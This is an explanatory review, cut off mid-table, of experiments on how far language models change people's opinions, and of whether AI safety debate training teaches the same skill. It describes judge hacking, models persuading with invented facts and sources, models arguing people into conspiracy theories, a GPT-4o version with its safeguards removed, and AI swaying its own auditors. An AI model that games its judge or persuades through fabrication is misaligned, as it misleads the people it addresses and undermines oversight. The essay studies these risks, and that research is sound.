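# Language models persuading people, and whether debate training rewards the same skill

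## What would it mean for two kinds of persuasion to be the same skill?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. Researchers study how well these models argue for a position in two different settings. Social scientists have models talk with members of the public and measure whether people's opinions change. AI safety researchers have models argue before a judge, often another language model, and train them to win. It is unclear whether the two settings require the same skill, so training a model to persuade a machine judge may or may not also make it better at persuading people.

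### The two settings

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical human experiment, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to promote a particular stance, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If average agreement ends at 58 in the group that had the persuasive conversation and at 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 pp. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group also had a chat, but on a neutral subject, so that chatting alone could not explain the difference.

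In debate training, by contrast, two models argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a judge decides who wins. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a model read a short story that the judge could not see. Each copy defended one of two answers to a question about the story, making two speeches that quoted from it. The judge, also a language model, then picked a side and gave its confidence, which served as the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution.

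In *consultancy*, a single model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues assigned their consultant the correct answer half of the time. By this definition, the usual experiment with human participants is closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody contradicts the model.

### Why debate was proposed

The idea of training models to debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which addresses how people can tell a model in training which behaviour is good. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the behaviour. For others, a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. The hardest tasks are those where a person can't tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to spot. For these, the paper proposes that a second system point out the flaw and the first reply,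 until the dispute narrows to something a person can judge. In its example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand.

The argument has a formal version. Let $H$ be the judge, a procedure that looks at a question $q$ and whatever the players have shown it, and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. A single system that tries to satisfy the judge looks for an $x$ such that $H(q,x)=1$. With an opponent the condition becomes

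$$\exists x\,\forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1,$$

so that Alice needs an argument $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Each further round adds another layer. If the judge can only do computations that take polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question), a lone system can at best settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Perfect debaters with polynomially many rounds can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe to be a far larger class.

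But this theorem lets the designer choose $H$ to suit the problem. A real judge has blind spots, and perfect play is whatever wins with that judge, blind spots included. Irving and colleagues therefore rest the proposal on a claim they treat as empirical, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues with images of handwritten digits shows how much the outcome of a debate depends on the judge and the rules. Two players took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. The researchers suspected this was because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player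 couldn't show the dark patch where an 8 would have been white.

The judge in the original proposal was a person. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates, with occasional checks in which a person and the model judge the same one. Arnesen and colleagues followed that plan fairly closely, tuning their judge on human judgments. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller general-purpose model and left it unchanged throughout. The less closely the model judge copies a human one, the more the proposal depends on the assumption that arguments that persuade the model also persuade people, which the training was not designed to ensure.

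### Why transfer to people matters

If the skill learned in debate training does work on people, a developer could train debaters cheaply with a model as judge and then have them debate before human judges. Those judges would see the strongest considerations on each side of a question they could not have settled alone, which is what debate was meant to achieve. But the same training could also produce a model that can make whichever side it argues look right. Irving and colleagues raised this worry and answered that the opponent has a strong incentive to expose misleading arguments. That answer no longer applies if someone later deploys the model as an ordinary chatbot, because it keeps whatever it learned about being convincing but no longer faces an opponent.

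People may be poor substitutes for that critic. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The same paper warns that AI systems with aims of their own could sway the people who audit them.

If the skill did not transfer at all, we would have one less reason to fear debate training, but we would also lose most of the reason to think that debaters who have practised on machine judges will help human judges.

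### How the settings differ

| Feature | Human persuasion experiments | Debate training |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A person, usually a paid online participant | A language model, either weaker than the debaters or without access to their source text |
| Opponent | Usually none | A second player who argues the other side or criticises |
| Prior opinion | Recorded before the conversation | Usually not recorded |
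| Outcome measured | Final agreement on a 0–100 scale, against a control group | The judge's verdict or confidence |
| Known right answer | Usually none, as with political issues | Yes, mainly for checking results afterwards |
| Limits on length | Two to ten turns, often with long replies: Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 counted 294 words on average | Two speeches per side for Arnesen and colleagues; critiques of at most 50 to 150 words for Kenton and colleagues |
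| Source of the reward | Usually none, because the experimenters use models as released; sometimes a prediction of how far a reply will move a person | The judge's confidence or share of votes |

Some experiments are useful because they break the pattern. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader steered them towards the right option on some questions and the wrong one on others. This is very nearly consultancy with a human judge. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, so the persuadee (the person whose opinion the persuader wants to change) was also the opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models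 Do Not*, showed debates with a limit of 100 words per turn to people whose beliefs they had recorded beforehand. The debaters followed instructions and had no debate training. The rows of the table can evidently vary one at a time, so it should be possible to explain a difference in results between the two columns.

### Measuring transfer

Suppose that a laboratory saves a copy of a model, trains the model to debate, and then tests both versions with the model judge and with people. *Transfer* is the gain with people that the training caused, divided by the gain with the model judge, both in standard deviations:

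$$T=\frac{(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})/s_P}{(J_{\text{after}}-J_{\text{before}})/s_J}$$

$P$ is the persuasive effect on people, and $J$ is the judge's average confidence in the model's side. The standard deviation $s_P$ measures how widely people's final opinions spread around their average, and $s_J$ measures the same for the judge's confidence across debates. Dividing $P$ by $s_P$ and $J$ by $s_J$ puts them in a common unit.

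All the numbers in this example are invented. The model shifts people's opinions by 8 percentage points before training and by 10 afterwards. Final opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, so the gain with people is 2/25, or 0.08 standard deviations. The judge's average confidence in the model's side rises from 50% to 62%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the gain with the judge is 12/30, or 0.40. Transfer is 0.08/0.40 = 0.2, so the standardised gain with people is one fifth of the gain with the judge. A value of 1 would mean equal standardised gains, 0 would mean no gain with people, and a negative value would mean that training made the model less convincing to people.

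The choice of unit can change the picture considerably. In the quiz experiment, participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often than they followed paid human persuaders, by 10.31 points when the advice was wrong and by 3.48 points when it was right. That is a threefold difference. But participants also varied far more in how often they accepted wrong advice. With the standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report, the two leads come to roughly 0.35 and 0.20, which is less than twofold. (These figures compare two kinds of persuader and say nothing about training.)

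The denominator, the gain with the judge, also has to be measured against a fixed opponent, because a debater facing a copy of itself wins half of its debates however good it becomes. Part of that gain may be *judge hacking*, which means winning the verdict by exploiting the judge's errors or biases without having the better case. A second model judge that played no part in the training provides an easy first check. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained to persuade one language model also became more persuasive to two others. Arnesen and colleagues compared the verdicts of their training judge with those of a different model, and found that win rates at successive stages of training correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only at 0.51 for consultants. Both studies made these comparisons only with model audiences, and a correlation doesn't measure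 the size of a gain. The gain with the second judge could be a tenth of the gain with the first and the correlation could still be 0.98.

### Three hypotheses

There could be one general skill of making a case that hardly depends on the audience. Transfer would then be close to 1 whether people read a debate, chat about politics or take a quiz. It should also run in both directions, so a model trained on people's reactions would win more debates before a model judge.

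Alternatively, the two settings may share some components and differ in others. Finding relevant evidence and stating it clearly seem likely to help with any audience. Rebutting an opponent helps only when there is one, and responding to a person's reasons for an opinion has no obvious counterpart when a judge hasn't given any. Transfer would then lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the test. It would be higher when people judge a short debate about a question with a right answer, and lower when they chat at length about immigration. Almost any result between 0 and 1 fits this hypothesis, so it is useful only if its supporters name the shared component in advance and predict where transfer will rise and fall. For instance, they could stop a trained debater from quoting evidence and see whether its gains disappear with both audiences.

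The remaining possibility is that the skills are separate, and that debate training mostly teaches a model to handle a particular judge or format. Transfer to people would then be near 0, even if the gain before the judge is large. It might be negative if the judge rewards habits that people dislike, such as repetition. If the gain also failed to carry over to a second model judge, that would support this hypothesis, but success there would not rule it out, since language models may share weaknesses that people lack.

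### What success with people does not show

The models in the human experiments did not learn to persuade through debate training. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues used released commercial models with instructions to argue from information, as did Liu and colleagues with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models for persuasion, but on records of conversations with people. These experiments show what effect language models can have on people's opinions, but they did not test what debate training would add.

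Even if the models that won the most debates also moved people the furthest, that would be weak evidence of a shared skill, because models that do well at one thing tend to do well at most things. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reported a single general factor behind the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one again across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The factor may not be an ability in any interesting sense. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors of this kind often stand in for model size. Bigger models could win more debates and change more minds for unrelated reasons.

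Disagreement between the rankings would also be hard to interpret, because differences in post-training can evidently hide a real relationship as easily as differences in size can create a false one. The 2025 experiments found that persuasive effect rose by 1.83 percentage points for each tenfold increase in scale among models given the same conversational training. Among models post-trained by their developers, they found no reliable trend. Two releases of GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in scale differed by 3.50 percentage points.

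An experiment would settle the matter if it started from one model, varied only the training, and randomly assigned participants to the resulting versions. It should run both with and without a common length limit, because debate training often caps how much a player may write, and a model that had merely learned to be brief could look unpersuasive for that reason alone. In the 2026 experiments, AI led coached human debaters by 4.1 percentage points, but the lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and human-length replies. The experiment also needs a third version of the model, given the same amount of training on the same questions but without a debate. Comparing the debate-trained model only with the untrained one would not separate the effect of debate from the effect of extra training.

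## How much do language models change people's opinions?

In most of the experiments below, a conversation of a few minutes with a language model moves the average participant's opinion by between 2 and 15 points on a 100-point scale. The size of the shift depends heavily on the subject. It is harder to say whether a person would have done better, and the answers vary with who that person is and how much time they have.

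### The standard experiment

In the design introduced above, a computer randomly assigns participants to a persuader or a control condition, and they rate a statement before and after. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups' average final ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the persuader.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the statement is "The city should ban cars from its centre" and that both groups start at an average of 42. The group that talks with the model rises 11 points to 53. The control group rises 2 points to 44 even though nobody argued with them, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages, 53 − 44 = 9 percentage points.

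That subtraction doesn't use the first ratings. Researchers collect them mainly for precision, and typically estimate the effect with a regression such as

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau D_i+\beta X_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is person $i$'s final rating, $X_i$ is their first rating, and $D_i$ is 1 if they met the persuader and 0 if they didn't. The constant $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\varepsilon_i$ covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained, and $\tau$ is the persuasive effect. People who start out in favour mostly end up in favour, so the term $\beta X_i$ accounts for much of the spread in final ratings and leaves less noise around $\tau$.

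Some papers report the change in the average rating and others the change in the share of people in favour, and both are described as percentage points. An effect of 9 points therefore does not necessarily mean that 9% of people changed their minds. If everyone moved from 42 to 51 on a 100-point scale, the average would rise by 9 and the share of people above the midpoint would go from none to all. If everyone moved from 20 to 29, the average would rise by the same amount, but nobody would cross the midpoint.

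### Written arguments and debates with GPT-4

In 2024 the usual test was still a single written argument. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared five versions of its model Claude with human writers. They picked 28 subjects on which few people have settled views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side. Three people each wrote about 250 words in support of each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The models wrote arguments of the same length in response to four different prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated their support again.

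The human arguments changed readers' opinions the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Among both small and large models, newer generations were more persuasive than older ones. Most readers either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point.

These scores are not persuasive effects as defined above, because no control group rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. As a control, Durmus and colleagues instead had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Those readers hardly changed their ratings, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read. But people who won't change their rating of an indisputable fact may still raise their rating of a claim about space ethics to be helpful.

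*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested debates instead of single arguments. It is the enlarged, published version of the 2024 trial with 820 participants. The 2025 version gave each of 900 Americans one of 30 propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to defend regardless of their own opinion. Their opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant, argued the other side. They had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

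Without that information, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent. The odds of a participant reporting higher agreement with the opponent's side were 21.9% higher with GPT-4, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher. When GPT-4 had the information, the odds were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it, with an interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. The paper also reports this result as a 64.4% chance (1.812/2.812) that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent, leaving out ties. Neither figure measures how far people moved, but a simpler analysis put the difference at 0.36 points on a five-point scale, which is 9% of the distance from bottom to top.

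GPT-4 managed this with one or two sentences per stage, as its instructions required, while the human opponents wrote more. Participants tended to finish closer to the side they had been told to defend, in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information about them. Arguing for a position may have made them believe it a little more, and a persuasive opponent would have had to overcome that effect first.

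Because of a calculation error, the original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) put the advantage at 48.7% higher odds, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07), which is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat ordinary human opponents, but not whether the information was the reason. Other experiments suggest the information may not matter much. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers had no statistically significant advantage over messages written for everyone.

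### Conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in an election in the US, Canada or Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, participants in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less, even though they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

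The American shifts were small. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports shifts of two to three points on a 100-point scale among about 2,300 people after three rounds of conversation. Roughly a third of the shift remained a month later. Likely Trump voters who talked with the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her, which Bailey and Torres (2025) describe as about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

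The fourfold ratio implies that the average advertisement moved people by only about one point. The ratio is also rough. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that the figure for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants and settings.

### Models and people on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared a model directly with human persuaders. It included seven studies from 112 records, with 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. Two of the estimates come from the debates with GPT-4.

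Hedges' $g$ puts the studies on a common scale. It is the model's average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If final opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the models would lead by half a point, with an interval from 1.2 points in favour of human persuaders to 2.3 in favour of the models. Because $g$ measures only the difference between the two, it would be zero if neither had any effect, and also if both moved opinions by ten points.

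The 12 estimates behind the average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of this variation came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. The confidence interval is for the average, so the result of a new experiment could easily fall outside it.

Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, nor the subject, nor the choice between a single message and a conversation explained on its own why results varied between studies. Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversations were much more persuasive than single messages in this analysis. This is weak evidence, because the analysis fits six coefficients to 12 data points and implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They also warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

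The pooled estimate is also based on old models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen and colleagues tested seven models released during 2025. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. One issue was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state tuition, the lower fees that public colleges charge state residents. Some participants watched an unrelated video, some watched a 43-second video advertisement in which a person argued in favour, and some chatted with one of four models that made the same case. Compared with the unrelated video, the advertisement raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chats raised it by 20.3.

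Those figures are shares of people. On the underlying five-point scale, Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots moved the average by 0.569 of a point and the advertisement moved it by 0.415. The scale spans four points from bottom to top, so these shifts equal 14.2 and 10.4 points out of 100. The chatbots' effect is a little over a third larger than the advertisement's on this measure, compared with about 50% larger when measured by shares of people.

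The chatbots also had more time and words to persuade people. The median conversation lasted seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, and participants could continue for more than eight minutes. A campaign manager who already has a voter's attention would want to know that the chatbot uses it better. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the model argues better than a person would in the same eight minutes.

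The other issue was the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against an increase to $15 an hour. A technical fault left the advertisement blank, so Chen and colleagues used its effect from an earlier experiment. Reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones reduced that effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The two groups seemed fairly similar in their measured characteristics, but the adjustment still removed almost 40% of the effect. Comparisons between experiments with different participants, including the one between the election chatbots and older advertisements, could be off by at least as much.

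In November 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models, this time without an advertisement. Each chatbot argued against the view the participant had stated at the start. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
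| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |

All four models were much more persuasive when they argued for the policy. That could be because the case for it is easier to make, or because its opponents were easier to persuade. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since participants' own opinions determined which side they heard.

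The ranking of the models is less certain than the table suggests. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's effect was 6.0 points larger than Grok's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's effect was 2.2 points larger than GPT-5's, but each model's effect had a standard error of 1.4 points, so the two could easily be equally persuasive.

Newer models may persuade better than older ones. Grok 4 took part in both experiments, so the other models can be roughly compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9, and GPT went from 1.0 behind with GPT-4.1 to 3.8 ahead with GPT-5. That all three gained on Grok suggests real progress within a few months, but the evidence is weak. The chatbots argued one side in the first experiment and both in the second,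 and the changes are not large compared with their standard errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making models more persuasive, but neither experiment isolated capability from other differences between releases.

### Why the studies disagree

The subject probably matters most. An average advertisement for a presidential candidate moved people by about one point out of 100, and the advertisement about college tuition moved them by ten, though both are short videos made by people. A chatbot that moves people by 14 points on tuition is therefore not necessarily a better persuader than one that moves them by 4 points on Donald Trump.

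The evidence is mixed on whether conversations persuade people more than single messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than static messages in a study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg and colleagues. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as static text and as people paid to persuade.

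These results may conflict less than they seem to. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 3.5 points either way. A trial of that size would often find no statistically significant difference between a conversation that moved people by 9 points and a text that moved them by 6, even though the conversation was 50% more persuasive. Walter's two trials had 811 and 838 participants across all groups.

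The choice of format may also hide differences between models. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) raises the possibility that larger models have persuasive abilities they can't use in a 200-word message.

Instructions can change which models are most persuasive. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to persuade with information. GPT-5 had the largest effect of any model with the plain instruction (20.4 points) and the smallest with the information instruction (11.0). Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was 17.4 points with the plain instruction and 20.3 with the information instruction.

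The human side of the comparison also differed between studies. Durmus and colleagues used members of the public writing for a bonus. Salvi and colleagues used participants typing against the clock, often for a side they didn't believe in. Chen and colleagues used an advertisement made in advance for a general audience. A model could match the first, match or beat the second and beat the third without becoming any more persuasive. None of the three comparisons shows how it would fare against a skilled human debater.

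### What debate has that these experiments lack

In all of these experiments, the people being persuaded report their own opinions, which is different from judging who argued better. Someone can keep their opinion despite finding the opposing argument excellent, or shift a little out of politeness even if the argument was poor. This also applies to the debates with GPT-4, where the person whose rating counted was one of the debaters.

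Those debates were also the only experiments with an assigned opponent. In the other experiments, the model faces only the objections participants think of and bother to type. In those with newer models, the median participant wrote 68 words in the whole conversation, about a tenth of what the chatbot wrote. This leaves room for tactics that might fail against a competent opponent. Of the four prompts Durmus and colleagues tried, the one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources was the most persuasive overall.

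Rebuttal, which is central to debate, may even make a model less persuasive in conversation. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, including challenging or rebutting the participant's position. Each extra point on that strategy was associated with a third of a point less movement on the five-point opinion scale. The cause may run the other way, since stubborn participants give a chatbot more to rebut. Contradicting an opponent in front of a listener is also different from contradicting the listener, so a model could be good at the first and bad at the second.

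Finally, most of these questions have no right answer. If someone moves ten points on the minimum wage, we can't check whether they ended up closer to the truth, so there is no equivalent of judge accuracy. The freezing point of water does have a right answer, but readers already knew it. Among the seven studies in the meta-analysis, only *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) gave people a quiz with right answers they might not know. It contributed 708 of the 17,422 participants.

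## How do AI dialogues reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and does being right help the persuader?

Most of the conspiracy theories people name are false, so we can usually tell whether a change of opinion was a move towards the truth, unlike with most of the political questions above. Researchers have also had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories, which tests whether the true side is easier to argue for. Debate training depends on the true side having a similar advantage.

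### The 2024 experiments

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Psychologists have often attributed belief in these theories to needs such as control or feeling unique, so they expected evidence to change few believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that believers had rarely seen good counterevidence. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. A general rebuttal will miss much of this evidence, but a language model can respond to whatever each person brings up.

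Participants first described a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated their theory 50 or higher counted as believers. A computer then assigned each believer to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, 60% about their theory and 40% about a neutral subject, such as firefighters or whether dogs are better than cats. For the first group, the model received the person's theory, evidence and rating, and an instruction to talk them out of the theory. Its replies had no length limit and often ran to hundreds of words. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated their sentence again.

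The two experiments included 2,190 believers. In the first, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The often-quoted figure of 20% is the fall relative to where people started, such as from 80 to 64, not the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but with less confidence.

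The conversation also had some effect on people who seemed hard to persuade. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, though the interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4.

Costello and colleagues contacted the participants of the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't reply, but even if they had all returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points. By comparison, only about a third of the effect of the American election chatbots remained after one month.

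The first experiment also measured belief in 15 well-known theories, most of which had not come up in the conversation. Average belief in the theories that participants had accepted at the start fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The difference was still 5.3 points after two months. In the second experiment, people who had discussed their theory became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted it and to argue with other believers, although these were only stated intentions.

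A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a set of example conversations and rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false. The model was therefore persuading people with accurate claims, but that doesn't show that accuracy was necessary. One hint that it may be is that the conversations did not lower belief among the roughly 1.2% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. But that group was only about two dozen people, and the estimated effect was a rise of 6.5 points, with an interval from a fall of 39 to a rise of 52. The model may also have conceded that these conspiracies were real instead of arguing against them as instructed, in which case the result doesn't show how people respond to a determined liar.

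### The correction to the data

Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the expression of concern that the journal *Science* issued about the article in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that correcting the analysis did not change the direction, statistical significance or substantive size of the results. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

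In September 2026 the researchers uploaded the corrected data to the Dryad archive as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of believers with complete ratings is now 2,044 instead of 2,190. The archive still lists a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original analysis, so they may change somewhat.

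### Which part of the conversation changes minds?

A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo differs from an ordinary argument because the model is polite, writes at length, knows a great deal and isn't human. To find out which of these differences matter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people (*Just the facts*, 2025).

The dialogues still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, asked them to debate it, or made the model concise. They also worked when the model offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that failed was one in which the model had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. According to MIT Sloan, a model that presented evidence without friendly chat worked.

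If the eight groups were equal in size, each version had about 160 participants. If changes in belief also varied as much as in the 2024 experiments (a standard deviation of about 15 points), the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be a little over 3 points. The experiment could therefore have missed small effects of politeness or length. But an effect of 12 points or more that disappears without counterevidence is much too large to attribute to chance.

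Other experiments suggest that it matters little whether people think they are talking to an AI or whether its arguments appeal to their values. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested 955 people and found that the conversations also reduced belief among participants who thought the AI was human. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had a model talk with Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to participants' values did not differ significantly in effect from arguments tailored to the information behind their claims.

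These results suggest that persuading people and debating could share one skill, finding evidence that bears on the exact point in dispute. The concise version worked, which is encouraging because debate training often limits how much a player can write. The version in which people debated the AI is less informative than it might seem, because a participant typing objections is a far weaker opponent than another model.

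However, none of the eight versions supplied false evidence. The version without counterevidence shows that people need to hear something they believe is evidence, but a model that invented its facts might have persuaded them equally well.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Beliefs tied to prejudice could be harder to change, since a person may hold them because of how they feel about a group rather than because of evidence. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another talked with the model about working from home. A third only read a statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

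The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the bare statement. The second comparison is more informative because participants who wanted to give a socially acceptable answer had just as much reason to do so after reading the statement. Most of the effect therefore probably came from the arguments.

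Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the effect remained after about a month. Average belief in the debunking group started at 82.3, fell to 67.4 after the conversation and rose only to 70.3 a month later. The estimate is lower than the 80% these averages alone would suggest because belief in the control group also fell in the meantime. The effect was less durable than the 2024 article reported, but still substantial.

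The conversation did not significantly improve attitudes towards Jews among participants as a whole. Among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view, it raised favourability by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control conversation. It reduced belief somewhat less among the participants who endorsed antisemitic theories most strongly.

### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

In all of these experiments the model argued for the side that was true or very probably true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for both sides. They recruited 3,996 Americans over four experiments and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 took part, which left room for the ratings to rise or fall. An automated fact-check classified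 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

A computer assigned each participant to a model that argued either for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to remove its safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models from different developers. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence on either side. The table shows the average change in belief toward the model's side, in points out of 100.

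| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
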